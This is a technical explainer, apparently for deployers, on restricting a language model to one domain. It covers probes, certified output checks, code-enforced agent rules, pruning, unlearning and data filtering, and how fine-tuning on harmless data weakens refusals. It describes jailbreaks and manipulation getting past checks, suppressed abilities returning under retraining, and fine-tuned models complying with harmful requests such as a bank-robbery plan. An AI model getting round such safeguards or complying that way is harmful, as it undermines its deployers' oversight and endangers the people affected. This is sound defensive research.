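3. It scales each layer's average to length 1, so that no layer dominates, and joins the averages into one long list. For Mistral 7B, with 32 layers of 4,096 numbers, the list has about 131,000 numbers.
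4. A small neural network reads the list and decides whether to accept or refuse.

Training changes only the small network. When the accepted tasks were classification and writing, the probe refused 91% of unseen kinds of off-topic request, more than any other method, but it also refused 19% of the requests it should have accepted. With maths and programming as the accepted tasks, the rates were 93% and 4%. In a week with 950 proper questions and 50 off-topic ones, the probe would stop about 46 off-topic questions and refuse about 180 proper ones at the first pair of rates. At the second pair, it would stop about as many off-topic questions and refuse 38 proper ones.

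The probe's results were also the most stable when Yunis and colleagues varied the amount of training data, and on sentiment analysis it resisted automated rewriting better than any other method. But it adds computing time and performed poorly on the smallest models. It also needs access to the model's activations, which companies that rent out models rarely provide.

Delcourt and colleagues ran a small replication with Llama 3.2. Their domain was the STEM questions in MMLU, an exam-style test, and their probe was a logistic regression, a very simple classifier. The table shows accuracy in percent. Questions the probe rejected counted as wrong, so good scoping means high accuracy in the first row and almost none below it.

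| Questions | 3B model | 3B with probe | 1B model | 1B with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM (the domain) | 50.7 | 43.5 | 38.2 | 20.1 |
| Humanities | 67.0 | 0.6 | 51.0 | 0.7 |
| Social sciences | 59.4 | 0.9 | 44.1 | 0.8 |
| Other | 65.9 | 4.3 | 52.3 | 2.3 |

The probe blocked nearly everything outside the domain. Delcourt and colleagues describe its effect inside the domain as minimal, but their figures support this only loosely for the larger model and not at all for the smaller one. If the rejected STEM questions were about as hard as the rest, the probe rejected about 14% of them on the 3B model and 47% on the 1B model.

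When the researchers instead asked the 3B model itself which questions were in the domain, its accuracy on humanities questions stayed at 54.5%, so it let most of them through. Peng and colleagues' probe for unanswerable questions had a similar advantage. However, telling physics from philosophy is easy, and neither set of probe experiments included anything like the question about the cracked wall. The garden centre would therefore have to run its own tests with questions that fall just outside its domain.

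### A guide model that checks the reply

The checks described so far come with test results but no guarantee. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) introduces VALID, a method that limits the probability of any given reply, whatever the customer types. VALID uses a second language model, the guide, which the deployer trains from scratch on text from the domain alone. For the garden centre, that text would be care sheets and answers about plants and orders.

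L(y|x) is the probability that the assistant's model writes reply y to prompt x, and G(y) is the probability that the guide writes y without seeing the prompt.

1. The assistant's model writes a reply y, which is N tokens long.
2. The software calculates log₂ [L(y|x) / G(y)], which is large when the reply is likely for the assistant's model but unlikely for the guide.
3. If the result is at most k · N, where k is a threshold the deployer sets, the customer gets the reply.
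4. If it is higher, the assistant's model tries again, up to T times in all. If every reply fails, the customer gets a refusal.

For example, if k = 5 and T = 1, the limit for a 20-token reply is 100. Suppose the assistant's model gives the tokens in two such replies an average probability of 2⁻¹. One reply is about spacing lavender, and the guide gives its tokens a probability of 2⁻⁴ each. The log ratio is 20 × (4 − 1) = 60, so the reply passes. The other explains a Python script, and the guide gives its tokens only 2⁻⁸ each. The log ratio is 20 × (8 − 1) = 140, so the software rejects the reply.

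The guarantee follows from step 3. A reply can pass only if L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y). On each try, the model writes y with probability L(y|x), so the chance that it writes y and the reply passes is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). With up to T tries, the chance is at most T times as large:

P(the customer receives y) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

The prompt x doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the limit holds for every prompt, including those an attacker has optimised. For the Python reply, G(y) is (2⁻⁸)²⁰ = 2⁻¹⁶⁰, so the limit is 2¹⁰⁰ × 1 × 2⁻¹⁶⁰ = 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. For the lavender reply, the limit is 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻⁸⁰ = 2²⁰, which is greater than 1 and so doesn't restrict the reply, as intended.

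An ordinary jailbreak makes the forbidden reply more likely, which raises the ratio, so the check rejects the reply. To get the reply past the check, an attacker has to find a prompt that makes the model less likely to write it.

#### The cost in medical questions

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on medical questions, using Llama 3 8B as the main model and a guide model with 184 million weights. They trained the guide on about 200,000 questions and answers from PubMedQA, a dataset based on medical research papers, and then on Llama's own answers to such questions. The training took about two hours on eight high-end graphics cards. For off-topic answers, they used a general reading test with its medical categories removed.

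As a plain filter at its best threshold, the method rejected 99% of the off-topic answers and only 1% of the medical ones. A certificate is harder to obtain because every off-topic answer in the sample must have a limit below a chosen value, so the worst answer determines how strict the threshold has to be.

| Limit on each off-topic answer in the sample | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| No certificate | 73.4% |
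| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

A question counted towards the score if Llama chose the right option and the check also accepted the dataset's correct written answer. The scores therefore reflect how many good answers the check would block, but don't measure the quality of Llama's own written replies. Allowing five tries made the limit only five times weaker and, at most thresholds, roughly halved the share of medical answers wrongly rejected.

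#### How much the guarantee covers

The limit applies to each reply separately, and there are many off-topic replies. Suppose a writer of Python explanations has eight sensible choices for each token. There are then 8²⁰ = 2⁶⁰ possible explanations of 20 tokens. If each has a limit of 2⁻⁶⁰, the limits add up to 1, so the assistant could explain Python every time without violating the guarantee. More generally, the combined limit for all off-topic replies of 20 tokens is 2¹⁰⁰ times the probability that the guide writes any of them. Bringing that down to one in a million would require the guide to go off topic with a probability of about 2⁻¹²⁰, which nobody could verify by testing.

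Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is impractical to calculate, so they certify the worst single answer instead. But their example uses a tolerance for the whole forbidden set to choose the limit for a single answer. They suggest that a company that receives ten requests per second and can tolerate one answer from the set per year should aim for a limit of about 10⁻⁹. That works if the set contains only one answer, but if it contained 1,000, the same limit would allow about 300 forbidden answers a year.

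The certificate also covers only the sample. A new off-topic answer has its own limit, which may be weaker than any the deployer has seen. Short answers are the most likely to have weak limits. With the numbers above, a five-token reply has a limit of 2⁻¹⁵, or one in about 33,000. In the medical test, the researchers focused on answers of at least ten tokens and removed any that could have been medical, such as "10 million people every year". This is reasonable for testing the method, but a real assistant would have to deal with such answers.

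Because the guide never sees the question, it can't detect when an ordinary reply is wrong for that question. In an example from the paper, a tax assistant may correctly reply "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due. The guide would also pass this reply if the question were how often to shower. At the garden centre, "Once a week" is good advice for watering many houseplants but could be disastrous for heart tablets. Training the assistant to repeat the subject of the question in its reply would help, since the guide would rate "Take your heart tablets once a week" as an unlikely sentence. The guide is also too weak to check whether an answer about plants is correct.

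The same check could block an emergency reply, because a guide trained only on care sheets would probably give a very low probability to "Call the emergency services or a poison centre now". The garden centre should either include the approved emergency text in the guide's training data or have its software send that text directly, without the check.

Despite these limitations, VALID could be useful for a few specific sentences that a company never wants its assistant to write, because the company can calculate the limit for each one. The company has to run the model itself or rent one that reveals token probabilities, and hold back each reply until the check is complete.

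### Rules on what an agent can do

If the garden centre lets its assistant look up, change and cancel orders, a wrong action can do more harm than a wrong reply. Ordinary program code can enforce many of the rules for these actions. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes six kinds of rule, mostly with examples from an airline. The table adapts them to the garden centre.

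| Kind of rule | Garden-centre version |
|---|---|
| Check before an action | Cancel an order only if it belongs to the customer who is logged in |
| Fixed output format | Reject any output that is neither a valid command nor a message to the customer |
| Fixed order of steps | Block every other command until the login succeeds |
| Control of information | Never pass another customer's address to the model |
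| Confirmation | Have the website, not the model, ask the customer to confirm a cancellation |
| Fixed reply | After a cancellation, show a standard summary that the model can't change |

The researchers reviewed the rules of three tests for agents: an airline's customer service, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant. Of the 126 relevant rules, code could enforce 93, or 74%. All but five of those needed only simple checks, most often before an action. The medical test had no rules of its own, so language models wrote them for the study. A hospital's real rules might be harder to enforce.

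They then ran the agents with the rules stated only in the system prompt, and again with code enforcing them as well. The second column shows how often the agents broke at least one enforceable rule when the rules were only in the prompt. With the code added, they couldn't break any of the enforceable rules, because the code rejects actions that would.

| Test and model | Tasks with a broken rule, prompt only | Tasks completed, prompt only → with code |
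|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% → 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% → 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% → 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% → 67% |

The better model broke fewer rules but still broke a rule in a fifth of the airline tasks. It broke a rule in 62% of 50 medical tasks in which the user tried to manipulate the agent. The rules didn't reduce the number of completed tasks, and that number rose by a statistically significant amount for the in-car and medical assistants. Hong and colleagues suggest that when an action fails, the agent gets an error message with the reason and can then try something permitted.

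For a risk assessment, the most important difference between a rule in code and a refusal is that persuading the model doesn't get around the rule. An assistant that has only learned to decline might cancel a stranger's order if the request is persuasive enough, but an assistant behind the first rule in the table can't. The rule limits only actions, though, so the assistant can still write a Python script in the chat window, which takes no command.

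Code can't enforce rules about tone, made-up information or anything else that needs judgment. One airline rule is not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A programmer could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but then "I want my money back" wouldn't count. The garden centre's rule to answer only questions about plants and orders also needs judgment, so a trained model or classifier still has to enforce it in conversation.

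### Combining checks

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of off-topic requests, and the assistant refuses a request if either of them flags it. Together they miss

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

When two checks each miss 10% of the requests they should catch, the share that gets past both depends on how much their errors overlap. If the errors are independent, the pair misses 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If the second check misses half of what the first missed, the pair misses 5%. If both always miss the same requests, the pair misses 10%, the same as one check alone.

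The same reasoning applies to on-topic requests that a check blocks by mistake. The table uses the garden centre's 10,000 requests, of which 300 are off topic, and assumes that each check wrongly flags 5% of the on-topic ones.

| Checks | Off-topic requests missed | Proper requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 30 | 485 |
| Two, with independent errors | 3 | 946 |
| Two, sharing half of their errors | 15 | 728 |
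| Two, with identical errors | 30 | 485 |

If the two checks' errors are independent, which is the best case for stopping off-topic requests but the worst for customers, the second check stops 27 more off-topic requests and turns away 461 more people with proper questions. The garden centre could instead refuse only when both checks flag a request. This would cut wrongful refusals to about 24, but 57 off-topic requests would get through. It could also run a fast check on every request and use a slower, more accurate one only when the first gives an uncertain result, as Chua and colleagues suggest.

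In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent. Two classifiers trained on data from the same teacher model will tend to make the same mistakes it does, borderline requests are hard for any check, and a disguised request may mislead everything that reads the customer's words. Attackers also keep trying until something passes every check. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues built a classifier to block only bomb-making, and attackers could still get around it.

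Checks that use different inputs should share fewer errors. An input classifier examines the question about showering, which VALID's guide does not use, and the guide examines a reply about Python that followed an innocent-looking question. The garden centre can measure the overlap by running both checks on the same 300 off-topic messages. If each check misses 30 and their errors are independent, both should miss about three of the same messages. If the garden centre finds 15 such messages, it should use the figures in the table's third row.

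QCon San Francisco's *How Airbnb Guardrailed Its AI Customer Support Agent* (2026), a summary of a conference talk, describes several layers of checks. Simple code first strips out encoding tricks, then classifiers check both the customer's message and the agent's draft reply. The system also removes blocked messages from the conversation history so that they can't influence later replies. This is a sensible precaution, because models in OffTopicEval went off topic much more easily once they had already done so.

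Before switching the checks on, Airbnb ran them in the background on real messages, recording their decisions without blocking anyone. One configuration would have blocked too many legitimate messages. The garden centre could do the same for a week and read everything the checks would have refused, starting with any message that mentions a child, a pet or poison. A message about an emergency has to reach the approved text before any scope check can stop it.

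## Removing off-topic abilities instead of refusing to use them

The garden centre's model can still write a Python script, even with every check described so far in place. A deployer that wants to remove this ability can train a small model from scratch, distil a general model into a new one, prune a general model, or make it unlearn particular subjects.

### What each method removes

A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, so it has only the abilities that its training text gives it. But this kind of training takes far more text than the garden centre has. If its 2,176 training pairs average 100 tokens each (an illustrative figure), they contain about 0.2 million tokens. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia to train a model with only 254 million weights. Developers who want a model without some ability therefore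 usually train it on broad text and filter out the unwanted subject.

Distillation trains a student network to match a teacher network's probabilities for each next token. A student that starts from random weights learns only from the teacher's outputs on the chosen text. Pruning deletes parts of a trained network, such as individual neurons, and removes an ability only if that ability depended on the deleted parts. Further training often follows to repair the damage.

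Unlearning keeps the whole network and trains it to do badly on one set of texts while doing as well as before on another. A simple version minimises

L = L_retain − L_forget

where each term is the prediction error on one of the two sets. RMU, a widely used alternative, pushes the model's activations on the unwanted texts towards a random direction.

To check that an ability is gone, a developer needs a test that refusals can't distort, such as a multiple-choice exam whose score can be compared with guessing. Even if the score is low, the ability may be suppressed but still present in the weights. Researchers therefore run a relearning test, in which they briefly train the narrowed model on the removed subject and compare its progress with that of a control model that had not previously been trained on it. If the narrowed model improves much faster, it still had most of the ability.

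The developer must also test general ability. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning tests on 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Some seemed to resist relearning only because unlearning had badly damaged the whole model.

### Why a narrow skill can need broad training

Training only on domain data can fail even when there is plenty of it. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) showed this with an artificial task. Each input is a string of 0s and 1s, and switches at the front select groups of four digits. The task is to determine whether the selected groups together contain an odd or even number of 1s. This is a simple skill involving four digits when one switch is on, and a composite skill involving 16 when all four are on.

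When the training data included the four simple skills, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite skill. When it contained only composite examples, none of 40 did, even after two billion of them. This is probably because a network can build the composite skill from the simple ones. If the four groups contain 3, 2, 1 and 4 ones, the simple answers are odd, even, odd and even. Two odd groups make an even total, so the network only has to combine the four simple answers to get the composite one. Networks with one hidden layer instead of two, which have fewer steps in which to combine answers, learned the composite skill in 19 of 40 cases and learned more slowly.

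Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad body of text. But deciding whether to delay a fuchsia order until after a holiday requires reading, working with dates and some arithmetic. A model trained only on pages about plants might never learn these skills well enough to answer that question.

### Entangled skills

If a narrow skill needs broad training, a developer could train a general model and then remove the other skills. Michaud and colleagues tried this on small networks that had learned two unrelated composite skills. They ranked neurons by how much removing each one changed the error on the wanted skill, then deleted them starting with the least important. They pruned as far as they could while still being able to restore the wanted skill to 98% accuracy with a little training. In many networks pruned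 this far, some of the unwanted skill could still be recovered.

The two skills were entangled, with some neurons important to both. Ordinary training rewards correct answers but not keeping each skill in its own neurons. Superposition may also contribute. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature is spread over many neurons. Entanglement varied a lot between networks that differed only in size or random starting point, so a developer can't assume that a result from one network will hold for another.

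A group-sparsity penalty can separate the skills. The researchers trained the network further on the wanted skill alone, minimising

L_wanted + λ · Σ_g √(Σᵢ θᵢ²)

where the inner sum covers all the weights θᵢ attached to neuron g, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a network needs two weights, 3 and 4. If they belong to the same neuron, the penalty is √(9 + 16) = 5. If they belong to different neurons, it is 3 + 4 = 7. The penalty therefore favours gathering useful weights in a few neurons and shrinking the others to zero. Weights that serve only the unwanted skill shrink too, because the training data no longer gives the network any reason to keep them.

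After this training, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing the wanted skill, and they could not recover the unwanted one at any level of pruning. This is good evidence that pruning can remove a skill, but the network was tiny and had only a handful of skills.

### Pruning compared with distillation

For language models, Michaud and colleagues chose predicting Python files as the narrow domain. They pruned Llama 3.2 1B, retrained it on Python, and compared the pruned models with new networks of various sizes, some trained directly on Python and others distilled from Llama 3.1 8B. The pruned models needed much less data to reach a given error at a given size, partly because they kept the benefits of Llama's pretraining and the comparison didn't count the pretraining data.

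In one run, the researchers removed half of the model's neurons and a fifth of the dimensions in the channel that carries information between layers. After 5,365 steps of retraining, the model returned to its original error of about 1.3 nats, equivalent to a typical probability of 27% for the correct next token. A model with randomly chosen parts removed reached 1.301 nats at the same step. Choosing the parts by their importance to Python helped at first but made no lasting difference, so the method had not found a separate set of Python neurons. The group-sparsity penalty also helped less here than in the small networks. Pruning without it and then retraining was more efficient.

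Pruning also did better in an experiment on recognising handwritten even digits. Pruned networks could reach 97% accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, which the other methods couldn't do reliably. Michaud and colleagues' results show that pruning is an efficient way to get a small specialised model. But they didn't test the digit networks or the language models outside their domains, so the results don't show whether the models lost their other abilities.

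### How much survives when a model is pruned for one domain

Mixture-of-experts models look easier to narrow. Each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025), Dong, Peng and colleagues pruned DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 experts per layer. They ran 25 examples from a domain through the model and scored each expert by how strongly the router used it, how large its output was and how much the experts changed each token's representation. They kept the 128 highest-scoring experts in each layer. The table shows test scores in percent.

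| Test | Full model | Pruned for maths | Pruned for coding | Pruned for science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 77.1 | 79.2 | 38.0 | 64.6 |
| Coding | 63.3 | 46.1 | 61.1 | 53.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 70.9 | 46.9 | 39.9 | 70.1 |
| Medical licensing exam | 92.7 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 75.9 |
| Finance | 82.1 | 58.2 | 53.0 | 57.5 |
| Operating a computer as an agent | 40.5 | 3.5 | 16.0 | 4.2 |

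With half the experts, each version did about as well as the full model in its own domain, but it also kept much of its ability in other domains. The maths version kept 73% of the full model's coding score, and the science version kept 84% of its maths score. Only the scores on agent tasks fell close to zero. Dong and colleagues suggest that pruning spares a core of experts used for general reasoning. In a separate test, they removed only the experts that were prominent in coding and in no other domain they studied, and the coding score fell only from 63.3% to 55.7%. Their aim was to save memory, so they had no reason to run relearning tests, and the lost abilities might return quickly.

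Dense models, which use all their weights for every token, may be even harder to narrow. In *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed a quarter of Llama 3 8B, deleting only neurons that mattered little to the chosen language, domain and task. In their multilingual experiments, the average score fell 17% on the tests the models were pruned for (from 46.7 to 38.9) and 20% on general tests (from 64.1 to 51.4), so the pruned models were weaker on both and barely narrower. The 70B model had similar losses of 21% and 23%. The method was meant to preserve general ability, so these results don't show that it failed, but they are a reason not to assume that a model pruned for medicine knows only medicine.

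An older study, *Pruning as a Domain-specific LLM Extractor* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), supports the same conclusion. It removed half the weights of Llama 2 7B, once for healthcare and once for law. Even in the parts of the network where the two selections overlapped least, 70% of the weights kept for one domain were also kept for the other, compared with 50% for two random selections. The paper describes the selections as quite different because the shared weights in those parts made up only 35% of the total, but each selection kept only 50%. The method deliberately protects weights that matter for general ability, which probably explains some of the overlap.

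### Whether unlearned abilities come back

Much of the research on unlearning uses WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological and other weapons. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports that a common unlearning method lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the biology questions from 64.8% to 38.9%. Further training for 25 steps raised the score to 61.0%, reversing 85% of the loss. The paper's own method slowed the recovery, with a score of 58.4% after 100 steps compared with 64.5% for the common method.

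Other recent results are similar. In the TRIAGE experiments, models treated with two versions of RMU regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested, including its own, withstood further training on related documents. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reported the most encouraging result. The model treated with its best method stayed close to a control model that had never seen the removed content. However, that test measured how easily the model could reproduce particular texts, which is narrower than an ability such as programming.

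Shilov and colleagues compared unlearning with two methods that act during pretraining. They used each method to try to produce a model without knowledge of biology, then measured how much biology text it took to bring each model to the level of an ordinary one.

| Method | Biology text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
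| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
| Confining biology to a few weights, then deleting them | 92 million |

The last method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. Training on articles labelled as biology changes only the reserved weights, which the developers set to zero after training. This avoids the entanglement that makes ordinary pruning unreliable, because the developers decide in advance where the knowledge goes. It also tolerates some labelling errors, since unlabelled biology text mostly changes the reserved weights too. The method needs about 5% more compute to reach the same general performance. However, the researchers tested it on a very small model and measured prediction error instead of performance on tasks.

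### Distillation after unlearning

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether unlearning fails only because it is imperfect. They trained one small model on English and Korean and a control on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the control until their outputs were almost identical, so that, judged by outputs, the unlearning was about as complete as it could be. In the relearning test, the bilingual model still learned Korean much faster than the control. A new network with random starting weights, trained to imitate the same control, learned Korean about as slowly as the control did. The results were similar when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division.

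This is strong evidence that identical behaviour can hide different abilities. It fits the finding that probes can read refused answers from a model's activations. It also suggests unlearning first and then distilling the result into a new network. Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods, and every student resisted relearning better than its teacher. Some came close to a model trained on filtered data. The result was weaker when the initial unlearning was poor, so distillation can't make up for it.

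Training a new network is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it:

θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. Distillation then repairs the damaged copy. With α at 0, the old model is unchanged, and a higher α makes the removal last longer but requires more repair. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing. On Gemma 2 2B, a more realistic test, it slowed the return of WMDP knowledge but lowered scores on a general exam by an average of 4.88%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the short distillation, which used a tiny fraction of the amount of text in the original training.

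Pruning needs less data than distillation because it keeps the pretrained weights, but those weights may also preserve unwanted abilities. A deployer that only wants a smaller model should probably prune, but these results favor starting with new weights when the goal is to remove an ability.

### Models that never learned the subject

The best evidence that a model can be kept unable to do something comes from filtering its pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about dangerous biology, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. These models did as well on unrelated tests as a model trained on unfiltered data. They also substantially resisted learning the removed subject through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about it, over ten times as much as models protected after pretraining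 could withstand.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, scored close to chance on two medical exams. It predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with 1/30 for filtering whole documents. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as much medical text to catch up with an ordinary model as one made to unlearn medicine with RMU. Filtering became more effective as models grew, although even the largest was small.

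A model that lacks off-topic knowledge still needs to be trained to refuse, because it may answer off-topic questions anyway. One of Rathi and Radford's models described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Removing the knowledge needn't make refusals harder to teach. After training to refuse medical questions, the model trained with medical tokens removed refused them twice as often as an ordinary model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. But models trained with whole medical documents removed refused general questions almost as often as medical ones.

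Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The models O'Brien and colleagues trained could use dangerous material when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Adding circuit breakers helped, but no defence they tested withstood an attacker who could both retrain the model and supply documents.

### What a risk assessment can credit

A risk assessment has to estimate what someone could do with the model, given the access they have. The same refusal or wrong answer in a test can justify very different conclusions.

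| Model | Credit against someone who can only send messages | Credit against someone who can retrain the model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | The refusal rate measured under attack | None; assume the general model's full ability |
| Had the ability suppressed | The lower test score, if it also holds under attack | A short delay, unless a relearning test shows more |
| Never had the ability | The low test score, unless the user can supply the missing material | The measured cost of teaching it |

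A user who keeps trying is more likely to get past a model's refusals. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and the reply will be as good as the general model can make it. If the model never had the ability, its replies should be equally poor however many times the user tries.

How much credit an assessor should give for a suppressed ability depends on who controls the weights. A company that offers the model only through its own service can prevent users from retraining it freely. If it lets customers fine-tune the model, it can reapply the unlearning afterwards, which *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* describes as requiring little compute. Once the weights are public, nobody can enforce either measure. The deployer's own fine-tuning may also bring the ability back, so the deployer should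 repeat the relearning test on the final model. A model shouldn't get extra credit just because it is described as pruned or distilled. Until someone has run a relearning test with a suitable control, the assessor should assume that the missing ability is only suppressed.

A model that never had an ability can still learn it. The tests by O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens, only about 0.05% of their pretraining data, so a well-funded group could train on far more. The benefit of leaving an ability out is that adding it takes extra data, time and skill, and evidence from small models may not hold for much larger ones.

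Removal also requires the developer to specify what to remove, so it suits a few dangerous abilities better than everything off topic. Even then, it can remove knowledge that the domain needs. If a developer filtered out all medical text, the assistant might no longer know that foxglove is poisonous.

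## Lost abilities and weakened safety after fine-tuning

Training a model for one domain can also unintentionally damage general skills that the domain still needs, which is called forgetting. The garden centre's assistant might learn about fuchsias but stop using the order system properly. The same training can weaken the refusals that the original developer taught the model, so an assistant trained only on plant questions might help a customer poison a neighbour's dog. The garden centre has to test for both problems separately, because either can happen without the other.

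### How a model forgets

SFT lowers the loss only on the training examples. The pruning experiments showed that many weights serve several skills, so a change that improves answers about plants can damage another skill. If no training example uses that skill, the damage doesn't raise the loss, so training doesn't repair it.

The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* gives scores after every stage of training. These models play characters in a video game and must also call software tools. To make the training data, the developers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet play the characters and a smaller model play the gamers, who asked about the game's world, prompted tool calls and tried to make the characters break their rules. The developers fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-8B on these conversations, then used reinforcement learning (RL) to correct length, format and repetition, and finally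 used distillation in two stages. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Test | Original | SFT | RL | Distillation, stage 1 | Distillation, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use overall | 24.8 | 12.5 | 12.6 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| One simple tool call | 75.8 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 74.8 |
| Several calls at once | 93.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| No call when no tool fits | 79.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 81.6 | 81.6 |
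| Knowledge of the game's world | 1.9 | 38.1 | 34.3 | 9.5 | 32.9 |
| Avoiding political topics | 82.0 | 97.7 | 97.4 | 98.2 | 97.4 |

SFT halved the overall tool score, but the damage was very uneven. The model could still make one simple call almost as well as before. It could hardly ever make several at once, and when no tool fitted the request, it made a call anyway about nine times in ten. At the garden centre, an assistant with this damage would pass a test of simple order lookups but fail on "Cancel the fuchsias and tell me when the roses will arrive", which needs two calls, and on "Do you like roses?", which needs none.

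Safety refusals improved during the same stage, probably because the training conversations included gamers who tried to make the characters misbehave. Reinforcement learning didn't bring the tool skills back, because its reward depended only on format, length and repetition.

To repair the damage, the developers went back to the original model and trained it to imitate the domain-trained one. In the first stage, the model in training writes a reply, and each token y gets a reward of

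r = ln p_domain(y) − ln p_training(y)

where the probabilities come from the domain-trained model and the model in training. If the model in training gives a token a 40% chance and the domain-trained model gives it 4%, the reward is ln 0.1 = −2.3, so training makes the token less likely. If they agree, the reward is 0 and almost nothing changes. These gentle corrections taught the model the style of the dialogue and left its tool skills intact. They taught it few facts about the game, because it almost never wrote those facts and so had nothing to be rewarded for. In the second stage, the developers used only conversations about the game's world and trained the model to match the domain-trained model's probabilities for the likeliest tokens. This restored most of the knowledge.

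The repair required two more stages of training and lost some domain knowledge (32.9, compared with 38.1 after SFT). When the developers repeated their experiments on the newer Qwen3.5-9B, they saw no comparable gains, because that model already kept to its characters well. Deployers who fine-tune a strong current model may therefore risk losing some of its abilities for little gain.

LoRA limits both forgetting and learning. In the KuaiRP developers' comparison, adapters easily learned the format of the dialogue but hardly any facts about the game. A higher learning rate taught them more facts but also caused overfitting, so the developers chose full fine-tuning, though they give no scores for the comparison. Models with adapters still forget. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds a term to the loss to protect old skills, and reports less forgetting when more datasets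 represent those skills. The garden centre plans to supply its facts by retrieval, so it hardly needs the extra knowledge that full fine-tuning can store.

### Harmless data and weaker refusals

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and others reported that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a chat model's refusals of harmful requests. They suggested that the model may forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may work against that earlier training. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured how often this happens and what changes inside the model.

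Researchers fine-tuned eight chat models on five ordinary datasets, which gave 138 fine-tuned versions, and sent each version 288 harmful requests. Each run used 1,600 examples, fewer than the garden centre's 2,176 pairs. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. It still refused after training on school maths problems, but began to lay out a plan after training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions.

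The type of data was a good predictor of whether refusals weakened. Among the LoRA versions of the seven main models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, with a median rise in compliance of 22 points. Dolly, another set of general instructions, weakened them in 18 runs, and a set of coding instructions did so in 15. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect, although the maths problems raised one model's compliance by 23 to 35 points. Cao and colleagues also list features of training data that earlier studies had linked to weakened safety, such as harmless examples that resemble harmful ones and examples that are unusual for their dataset.

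These features are warning signs at best. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety loss after LoRA training on the same maths problems, including in Llama 3.1 8B, which kept its refusals in the experiment by Cao and colleagues. The garden centre's training pairs look more like general instructions than maths problems, so the centre should expect some safety loss. The refusals in its training set might offset part of that loss, as the role-playing data seems to have done for KuaiRP, but the centre would have to test its model to find out how much.

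Cao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had erased the models' distinction between harmful and harmless requests. They trained probes on the original models' activations and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions, reading the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the reply. At each position they calculated d′, the measure used earlier to compare off-topic and on-topic requests. Here, d′ is the difference between the average probe scores for harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of the scores.

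Measured at the end of the request, every fine-tuned model had 97–113% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, even one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Measured just before the reply, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38%, compared with 87% for the others. The harmful requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

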